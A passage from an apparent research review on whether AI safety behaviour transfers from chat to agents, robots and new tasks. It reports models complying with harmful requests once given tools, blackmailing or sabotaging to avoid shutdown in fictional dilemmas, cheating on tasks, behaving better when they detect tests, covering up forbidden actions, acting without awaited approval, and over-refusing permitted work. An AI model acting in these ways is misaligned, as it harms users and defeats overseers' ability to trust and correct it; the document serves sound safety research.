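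These cases are harder to interpret because the final message comes after the tool calls. A model might look up the records, see what they contain and then decline to pass them on. It would still have broken the rule, but before refusing rather than after. Cartagena and Teixeira also didn't run a chat-only version, so their results don't show what the models would have done without tools.

Their comparison between models needs the same caution as Command-R's score. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%, but Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

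In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied a simpler decision, whether to open a web page. They gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and also asked the models to summarize the same pages. The models opened the page for at least 95% of the summary requests and for 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. In 33.6% of the harmful cases where a model opened the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The model had not yet seen the page, so the page's contents can't explain the refusal.

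Counting only tool calls would mislead in the other direction. Mistral-7B opened the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 65% of the remaining cases.

### What changes when tools appear

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues came closest to isolating the setting, in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). They left the user's harmful request unchanged and altered the instructions and tools around it in steps. First they told the model that it was an agent, then they showed it the tools but asked for an answer in prose, and finally they told it to use the tools. These are the refusal rates for four of their eight models:

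| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent | Tools visible | Told to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Calling the model an agent made little difference. Merely showing it the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, depending on the model. The four models behaved almost identically in chat, so a chat test would not have revealed how much they differed with tools. One caveat is that a language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked for harmful tool calls in the other versions. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

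Models may refuse less often as agents partly because of how their tools are described. Developers usually describe tools in a structured code format called a schema. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The researchers then built a safeguard that judges each request with the tools described in plain text, and restores the schema only for requests that seem safe. Across four models and two benchmarks, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that kept the schema during the safety check did worse, so the extra check alone does not explain the gain.

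### Refusal on a robot

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. One instruction was openly violent. The other four sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved. In text and in simulation, the refusal rates were:

| What the model had to do | Refused |
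|---|---|
| Give a user instructions | 73% |
| Say how it would do the task, having been told it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Move the grippers using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, with the objects named in the prompt | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints | 19% |

On a real robot, six models that moved the grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the joint angles refused in 41% of 252. The fairest comparison is between the 18% and the 84%, because in both cases the model believed it was controlling a robot and had a list of the objects. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

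Sun and colleagues read the records of the real trials to find out why the models complied. Most often, a model failed to recognize the object that made the task dangerous, which is a capability failure. Sometimes it recognized the object but did not work out what would happen. In one task involving two chemicals that are dangerous together, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. This second kind of failure is harder to classify, because the models could often explain the same dangers in text.

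The clearest cases of a rule failing to transfer came from the openly violent task, in which the target was a baby doll. GPT-5.6 Sol refused this task every time in text. When it controlled the simulated robot and had the same list of objects, it identified the doll as the target and attempted the task every time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that attacking a doll harms nobody, so the evidence is the change in behaviour. Behaviour could also change from compliance to refusal. Both Claude models gave a user instructions for this task every time, but on the real robot, models refused it more often than any other task. About half of the refusals made before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant.

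The study used only one wording for each task and five simulated trials for each combination of model, task and type of control, and a language model labelled those trials. These limits make the figures for single models and tasks uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 60 points that recurred on a real robot. Sun and colleagues add that models may refuse more often when a task looks like a test. If so, they would refuse even less often in ordinary use.

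### Training refusal in text and testing it on tools

Nawal and colleagues directly tested whether training models to refuse in conversation also makes them refuse when they can act. They trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training involved no tools, and its harmful requests differed from those in the test.

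| Model | Effect on harmful page visits | Effect on harmless page visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | down 61.5 points | still at least 94.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | down 54.8 points | still at least 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | down 19.6 points | still at least 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | down | fell to 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | not interpretable | stopped |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not interpretable | broken output |

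In three models, refusal carried over from text to tools without making the model avoid the tool. The failures in the other four don't show that transfer is impossible for them, because Nawal and colleagues used the same training recipe for every model, with one run each. That recipe may have been too strong for some. The tool could only read pages, so the result may not extend to tools that send money or delete files.

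They also compared the models' internal states when refusing in text and when calling the tool. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average over prompts that it answers. The result is the refusal direction. If each list had just two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for refusals and (1, 1) for answers, the refusal direction would be (2, 0), which involves only the first number. The direction for calling a tool comes from the same subtraction, applied to harmful requests on which the model did and didn't make a call.

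In all seven models, the direction for refusing in text pointed away from the direction for calling the tool, as one would expect if the two decisions were related. Compared with a shift in a random direction, shifting the models' states along the text-refusal direction lowered the rate of tool calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 12 in Qwen. The test was inconclusive for the other three models. Refusing in text and holding back from a tool call evidently rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, to a degree that varies by model.

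### Why doesn't refusal carry over reliably?

A simple explanation is that a model represents requests as less harmful when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this using a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. They scored requests along it and calculated how often a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure fell from 95% in chat to 81% with tools. Pan and colleagues measured a similar fall in the same model, from 93% to 74%. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised it to 89%, while keeping their format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 78%.

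Most of the signal survives, and the loss seems too small to explain why this model almost stopped refusing. Rodríguez and colleagues found a larger change in how the models used the signal. Among requests with the same harm score, the models refused far more often in chat than with tools, especially when the score was low, so a request had to look more harmful before a model with tools would refuse it.

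Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped how they choose words. Gupta and colleagues' experiments support a limited version of this. In four of their five models, the refusal signal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all rather than a permitted one. The weaker signal therefore explains some forbidden calls, but in most of the models it doesn't explain the majority of them.

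Neither account explains the difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of agent data. Nearly all the environments in which Anthropic trained Claude 4 to be harmless were chats without tools, and the model later misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could act. Adding tools and more varied system prompts to the training environments substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the requests didn't need the tools. This is the most direct evidence about training, but the two changes were made together. The test also measured misconduct that the model began itself, not its response to harmful requests.

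Text-only training worked for three of Nawal and colleagues' models, so more agent data can't be the only remedy. But a lack of agent data fits well with the evidence from inside the models. If a model sees tools in training mostly when it should use them, it could learn to treat them as a cue to act, as Pan and colleagues also suggest. The training data would then explain the higher threshold for refusal, so the two explanations are compatible. Rodríguez and colleagues caution that their experiments can't identify which stage of training is responsible. Nawal and colleagues propose a useful next step: train models on written refusals, on withheld tool calls or on both, with the same amount of training each time.

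## Does teaching the reasons behind a rule make it carry further?

Besides adding unused tools to chat-only training, Kutasov and colleagues ran experiments that changed how Claude learned the standard of behaviour. They hoped that a model that knows why a rule exists could work out what to do in situations its training never covered.

Developers can teach a standard through examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the ones that worry them. They can add an explanation to each example, or train the model on documents that state the standard and the reasons for it. Explanations clearly helped on the dilemmas that Anthropic used as its main test. It is less certain that they make a rule carry further, because the best training sets also differed in subject, quality and variety. Later training can erase the effect of the documents.

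### Three sets of examples

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude on three fictional dilemmas in which it works as an agent, has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one, Claude learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. As with a shortcut across lava, breaking the rule would help the agent reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three dilemmas.

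The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, filtered to keep only those in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

For the second set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model made the same choices as in the first set, but it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

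In the third set, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to loosen a rule that requires human approval for large automated defences. Claude explains why the accident that led to the rule still matters and suggests faster ways to get approval. It declines to set a new threshold, because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

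| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right choice with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice set worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, though it had only about a twenty-eighth as much text. But its success depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

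### Why the separate assessment matters more

Training on either the largest set of dilemmas or the advice set reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then tested both models with an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. This suggests that the two models had not learned the same standard.

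This gap is the evidence about transfer. After developers train a model on near copies of a test, a good score shows only that the model can handle that kind of scene. It could have learned to refuse whenever an email reveals a secret about someone who threatens to replace it, much as an agent can learn a safe route without learning about lava. The test also becomes less useful for detecting the wider problem, so the researchers call this kind of training risky.

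Explanations alone cannot account for the gap, since the largest set of dilemmas also contained them. The advice set differed mainly in who faced the dilemma and what it was about. The results therefore fit the more limited conclusion that ethical reasoning made the examples more effective, and that using situations unlike the test made the model less likely to learn something specific to the test.

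Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

Training aimed at one test can also improve results on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The agents aimed to raise scores on public benchmarks, and their best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. However, each method had to improve several benchmarks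 at once, so learning to handle one kind of situation would not have been enough.

### Documents instead of examples

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, before any training on conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not focus on blackmail or dilemmas like those in the test. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture with more emphasis on stories lowered it from 65% to 19%. These rates are not comparable with those for the training examples, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with much less other training.

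The researchers think documents help because a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. That text includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name should be irrelevant to the rule.

After training on the documents, some models went through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make them harmless. The benefit of the documents persisted, and the models continued to improve.

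### The same examples, two different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that documents can affect what a model learns from examples. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning on conversations. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave.

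The researchers began with conversations in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things could explain these preferences. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and generated documents about it. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, one on each set of documents, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

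The first model came to prefer affordable options in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the full effect needed both stages.

The documents determined which of the two values the model applied in new areas. But the experiment never gave a model an incentive to act against its value, so it provides little evidence about whether the value would hold when it conflicted with a goal.

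Li and colleagues tested that with dilemmas similar to Anthropic's. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The later conversations were simple exchanges with no tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
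|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misbehaviour. Documents helped most when there were few conversations. Without documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to get the same result. With 80,000 conversations, the largest number used, conversations with written reasoning were enough on their own to bring Qwen3 close to zero misbehaviour, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods.

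### Reasons or more detailed rules?

Documents about a spec contain both rules and reasons, so their success doesn't show that the reasons matter. Li and colleagues tried to separate their effects by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind them. The third split each rule into many more specific ones, until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text.

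Adding detail to the rules and adding explanations both reduced misbehaviour, which suggests that part of the benefit of explanations comes from saying more about what a rule covers. Explanations worked better than added detail against one kind of failure, in which the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

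This is the fairest comparison of reasons with rules in these studies, because it controls for length. It is evidence that explanations can stop a model from twisting a rule, but it covers only one family of dilemmas.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less successful attempt. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that face a choice and do the right thing. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received training in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, but no safety training.

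On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the model with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

In chat tests, the two models trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained on none. What the documents said about good behaviour made little consistent difference, though training on the subject may have helped. On agent tests, which checked for behaviour such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

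### Do these results conflict?

The studies tested different kinds of documents and followed them with different training:

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Claude base models | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | Principles and the reasons for them | Claude's constitution, plus stories | Scenarios in which an AI chooses well |
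| Amount of text | 41 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Training afterwards | Conversations that follow the principles | General conversations | Mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| Main agent test | Dilemmas about being replaced | Blackmail | Covert rule-breaking and cheating |

OpenAI used about eight times as much text as Li and colleagues, so the amount of text does not explain the disagreement. OpenAI's documents explained why the AI rejected the bad option, but they did not set out a general standard, and no later examples showed the model how to apply one.

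The companies also used different tests, except for the blackmail dilemma, on which their results mostly agree. In OpenAI's chat version, the model that had read about good behaviour did better than the one that had read about bad behaviour, and both did better than the model that had read no documents. The effect disappeared on tests of behaviour such as cheating at coding, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it.

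So the three studies are compatible. Training on documents can change a model's behaviour in dilemmas that resemble stories about AI, particularly if later training reinforces the same standard, but none of the studies shows that it also stops a model from cheating on ordinary work.

### Later examples that point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined the role of later training more closely. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. A charter sets out which crew should get each voyage, based on factors such as skill and how much work the crew has had that year. Price is not among its criteria. The motive that competes with following the charter is to hire the cheapest crew.

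The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined which motive the model learned from examples that fit both.

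The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that gave the job to the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. With the original assignments, the extra cost of the charter's crew had little effect on how often the model followed the charter. After the replacement, the model followed it much less often as the extra cost rose, as if breaking the charter were a penalty to weigh against price.

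In conversation, both versions knew the charter's clauses and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a model about a rule did not help predict whether it would follow the rule.

Another experiment tested clauses that appeared in the documents but that no fine-tuning example required. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models fully followed the clauses that were in the fine-tuning examples, even without the documents. The benefit shrank further when the researchers also replaced the documents' worked examples of the clauses missing from fine-tuning with descriptions.

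Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. These results support the idea that OpenAI's later training helped erase the effect of its documents.

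These experiments test documents more harshly than they test reasons, because some of the charter's clauses are tie-breaks, such as favouring the crew that has waited longest since its last voyage. A model could hardly derive their exact order from a general commitment to fairness. The researchers also ran most conditions only once. Still, a developer can't easily guarantee that less than 2% of a large training set rewards breaking a rule.

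### Quality, variety and models that notice tests

Examples alone can also produce broad changes. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* used a method similar to Li and colleagues' on Gemini 3 Flash, and found that fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits that held in unfamiliar settings. The content of the examples may matter more than whether developers use examples or documents.

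Who wrote the training answers is a confounding factor. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced a tendency to blackmail largely to the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the blackmail, while leaving those prompts out did not. Training on an answer can therefore pass on a habit that isn't visible in it. This might explain why 10,000 good choices had so little effect on Claude, while rewriting the advice had so much. The rewriting may have removed bad habits as well as adding better reasons.

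The training sets also differed in variety. The advice set covered many subjects, whereas the artificial dilemmas shared a structure with the test. More varied training helps even without explanations, as it did when models practised output rules over a wider range of limits. None of these studies kept the subjects, variety and writer the same while comparing examples with and without explanations on a separate assessment.

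Models can also behave well because they recognize a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two released models trained on artificial dilemmas, though that does not prove the training taught it to recognize them. OpenAI raises the same concern about training on documents, since a model that has read many accounts of AI systems facing moral choices may notice when it faces one.

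Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the problem. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It sets out research priorities and doesn't compare training methods.

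## How can a test change the goal and hold the rule fixed?

Many of the experiments so far changed several things at once. HazardWorld's main test changed the rewards, the maps and the wording of the rules, and Yu's workspace suite had new jobs, new tools and some new rules. To find out whether a new goal makes an agent break a rule, its developers have to decide in advance which goals it will practise with which rules, and then change one thing at a time.

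### A grid of goals and rules

Suppose an agent in a grid world has four things to fetch and four rules, each about a kind of ground it must not step on. That makes sixteen pairings:

| | No lava | No water | No grass | No sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fetch the ball** | training | held out | training | training |
| **Fetch the box** | training | training | held out | training |
| **Fetch the key** | held out | training | training | training |
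| **Fetch the lamp** | training | training | training | held out |

The agent trains on twelve of the sixteen goal-rule pairings and sees the other four only in the test. During training, it practises each goal under three rules and each rule with three goals. Each goal and each rule appears in exactly one held-out pairing, so a single hard goal or rule can't decide the result.

Building the test takes five steps:

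1. Write each rule as a check that a program can apply to the agent's actions.
2. Build rooms in which the forbidden ground lies on the quickest route and a safe detour exists. Put all four kinds of ground in every room, so that the agent can't guess the rule by looking at the floor.
3. Choose the held-out cells, leaving several training cells in every row and column.
4. Train one agent on the twelve training cells and another on all sixteen, for the same total number of episodes.
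5. Test both agents on the held-out cells, in rooms that neither has seen.

The agent that trained on all sixteen cells provides a baseline. If it steps on lava in 5% of its key episodes, and the agent that never practised that pairing does so in 20%, the missing practice accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. Comparing one agent's results for the key and the ball would be less informative, because the key might be harder to reach safely.

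The number of training cells also matters. Four cells, one in each row and column, would cover every goal and every rule, but each goal would appear with only one rule. The agent could then learn "avoid water when fetching the key" and ignore the stated rule, so training would encourage goal-rule entanglement. With three rules for each goal, the agent has to pay attention to the stated rule.

Studies of other skills also favour covering many pairings. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that image generators handled new combinations better after training on more distinct combinations, and that the number of combinations mattered more than the number of images. With three-quarters of the colour and shape combinations in training, the same share as in the grid above, the models got every held-out combination right. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization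 in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that robots still did poorly on new combinations after training on small sets, even though those sets included every instruction value at least once. Neither study involved a rule that the system could gain by breaking, so twelve cells may not be enough for obedience.

### Changing one thing at a time

The grid tests new pairings of familiar goals and rules. Other changes need their own comparisons, each starting from a case that the agent has practised, such as fetching the ball without touching lava:

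| What is new | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put a coin where the ball was and ask for the coin | Room, lava, rule and wording |
| Layout | Move the walls and the lava | Ball, rule and wording |
| Wording | Replace "do not touch lava" with "stay off the lava" | Ball, room and rule |
| Rule | Replace the lava with ice and forbid ice | Ball, positions in the room and form of the sentence |

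Swapping the ball for a coin in the same place does not change the length of the shortcut or the detour. The agent should already have practised fetching coins without any rule. The last row is only a comparison, because its rule is new.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Four goals, four rules and four layouts make 64. The robot study varied three such factors and used 16 training tasks that cover every pair of values from different factors exactly once. This gives varied training with few tasks, but it includes every pairing of a goal with a rule, so only the three-way combinations are new in the test. A tester who wants to hold out four goal-rule pairings has to remove the four tasks that contain them from training.

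A new task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the rule. To account for this, Slutzky and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 in customer-records software, once with safety requirements in GPT-5.2's instructions and once without. On new tasks, the average imitation error rose from 15.8 to 16.9 without the requirements and from 16.5 to 25.9 with them, so most of the larger increase came from the requirements rather than the new tasks alone. As in their quadcopter experiment, the error doesn't measure how often the model violates the requirements.

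### Controls

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the agent would have obeyed anyway or had no way to obey. Five controls deal with the main alternative explanations:

| Control | In the lava example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The same room, with no mention of lava | The agent avoids lava without being told |
| Irrelevant rule | A rule about ice, in a room without ice | Any rule at all changes the agent's behaviour |
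| Known solution | A path-finding program confirms that a safe route exists | Nobody could reach the goal and obey |
| Real gain | The lava route is shorter, by a known number of steps | The agent had no reason to break the rule |
| Matched cases | Crossing is permitted with fireproof boots and forbidden without them | The agent avoids lava altogether |

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) used the no-rule control to test agents that look for security flaws in computer networks. Each of 30 tasks has one version with limits on which systems the agent may touch and another without them. The environment, the objective and the program that checks the result are the same in both. The version without limits shows whether the agent can reach the objective at all.

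*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) shows the problem with leaving this control out. Agents took an unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their prompt had no rule against it and in 12.9% when it did. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of trials used different scenarios. For example, no agent that was forbidden to delete logs deleted them, but the paper attributes the low rates in such cases to what the models had already learned to refuse. Running each scenario with and without its rule would have shown how much the rule reduced unsafe actions.

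An irrelevant rule serves much the same purpose as a placebo. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in a test of whether pressure to finish makes agents break workplace rules. If an agent stopped early, the software sent it a notice that the message was automatic, followed by an instruction to continue. In the control, the software sent only the notice. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly between the control and no message, so the interruption by itself had little effect.

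ScopeBench and Unfinished-Bench are designed so that an agent cannot fully reach its goal without breaking the rule, and the correct response is to stop and report. This tests whether an agent will give up part of its goal, but an agent that gives up easily also does well. Lee and colleagues therefore included a version of each task in which the same action is permitted. One model, gpt-oss-20b, took the action least often in that version and often used no work tool, so some of its apparent obedience came from a lack of capability.

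To test whether an agent can follow the rules and still finish a task, the tester should confirm that the task can be finished within the rules. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) adapted 40 existing tasks for agents that operate a computer. They kept the instructions the same but changed the files or settings so that a careless solution would cause harm and a safe one was still possible.

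The agent also needs something to gain from breaking the rule. In the benchmark where a model falsified patients' laboratory results, Li and colleagues gave each agent a performance target that it could meet by breaking a constraint. To test whether a new goal changes obedience, the tester should keep the gain the same size, so that the incentive to break the rule doesn't change along with the goal. The tester can then vary the gain for one goal at a time to find out whether the agent breaks the rule when the gain is large enough.

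Matched pairs of cases can catch a system that avoids breaking a rule by also refusing what the rule permits. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *Deny Without Disabling* to test teams of agents that handle records, some of which they may pass on. One kind of pair keeps the scenario and the record the same and reverses the permission. Another puts two similar records with opposite permissions in the same episode. A system passes a pair only if it blocks the forbidden use and completes the permitted one. A reviewer that judged records only by their type withheld most of the forbidden ones but never passed a pair, because it couldn't tell forbidden records from permitted ones. A system that tracked each record's identity and enforced its permission passed about 99% of pairs.

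Yu ran a small test of this kind, offering agents permitted and forbidden targets in 41 situations. The permission has to be clear to people other than the designer. In one pair of cases from *DelegationBench* (2026), a user either explicitly requests a calendar edit or asks only for a review. Every model made the edit only when the user requested it, but most of the human annotators would have made it in both cases. When people disagree that an action is forbidden, a model that takes it may have made a reasonable judgment about what the user wanted.

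### Testing a change of wording

A test of wording has to show that an agent ignores changes that don't matter and responds to those that do. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear model for such a test. Its system turns an agent's past failures into small programs, called guards, that block forbidden actions. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, one rule requires the agent to select the thermometer before selecting the object to measure.

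The researchers took 39 recorded episodes containing 715 actions, of which the guards blocked 63. They then rewrote the agent's goal in five ways and ran the guards on the same actions again:

| Change to the goal | Change in blocked actions |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 |
| Clauses in a different order | 0 |
| Synonyms | 0 |
| An added distracting clause | 0 |
| A different meaning | 22 more |

The last row is essential because without it, a system that never read the goal would pass the test perfectly. Some of the guards do ignore the goal, including those that stop an agent from repeating a useless action, so no rewrite could affect them. The 22 extra blocks came from guards that depend on what the agent is looking for.

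These results don't show that language models are equally stable. The guards are fixed programs, and replaying recorded actions prevents the new wording from changing what the agent does. Testing a language model would require rerunning the agent with each version. It would also require running the original prompt several times, because a model can behave differently on identical prompts. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar design to agents based on language models, using seven rewrites that keep a problem's meaning and one that changes it.

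Zhao and colleagues rewrote only the goal. A test of rule-following should also rewrite the rule with the goal fixed, and include a version that reverses what the rule permits. For example, "Do not cross lava without boots" could become "cross lava only if you are wearing boots", which keeps the meaning. It could also become "you may cross lava without boots", which changes it. An agent that obeys the first two versions but still stays off the lava under the third may have stopped reading the rule.

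Someone also has to check the rewrites, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns. Changing "at most five steps" to "fewer than five steps" makes the rule stricter. The article also notes that two different answers from a language model can both be acceptable, so it is hard to tell whether a rewrite changed anything important. Tests of rules partly avoid this difficulty because a program can check whether the agent broke the rule in each version, even if it took a different route.

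### Forgotten rules and disregarded rules

An agent can also lose access to a rule in the middle of a job. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software that runs long jobs periodically replaces the record of the work with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, a later violation isn't evidence that the agent chose to disregard it.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, designed a test that separates these explanations. They varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether a summary had removed the rule, and whether the forbidden action was available. The task and the agent's actual permissions stayed the same, and the agent always had a permitted way to proceed. Five models attempted six tasks five times under each of the eight conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. These are the shares of runs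 with a violation, averaged over both levels of pressure:

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule still in view** | 0% | 9.33% |
| **Rule removed by the summary** | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't take an action that isn't available. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rule was missing and the action was available.

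Ying and colleagues then used ten new tasks, each of which put the agent under pressure and made a forbidden action available. The agents broke the rule in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted it, and in none of 250 runs when they could still see the original instructions. In one task, the operator asked for a plan to restore an earlier version of a failed service and told the agent to wait for approval before carrying it out. When the summary omitted the instruction to wait and mentioned only the failure and a version the agent could restore, the agent restored that version without asking.

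To check whether compaction itself was harmful, the researchers wrote summaries that kept the rule. On four of the ten tasks, agents broke the rule in 0% of runs with these summaries and in 87% of runs with summaries that omitted it. The 87% is higher than the earlier 62% because the researchers chose tasks that had produced many violations. The two conditions differ only in whether the summary includes the rule, so task difficulty and the presence of a tempting tool can't explain the difference.

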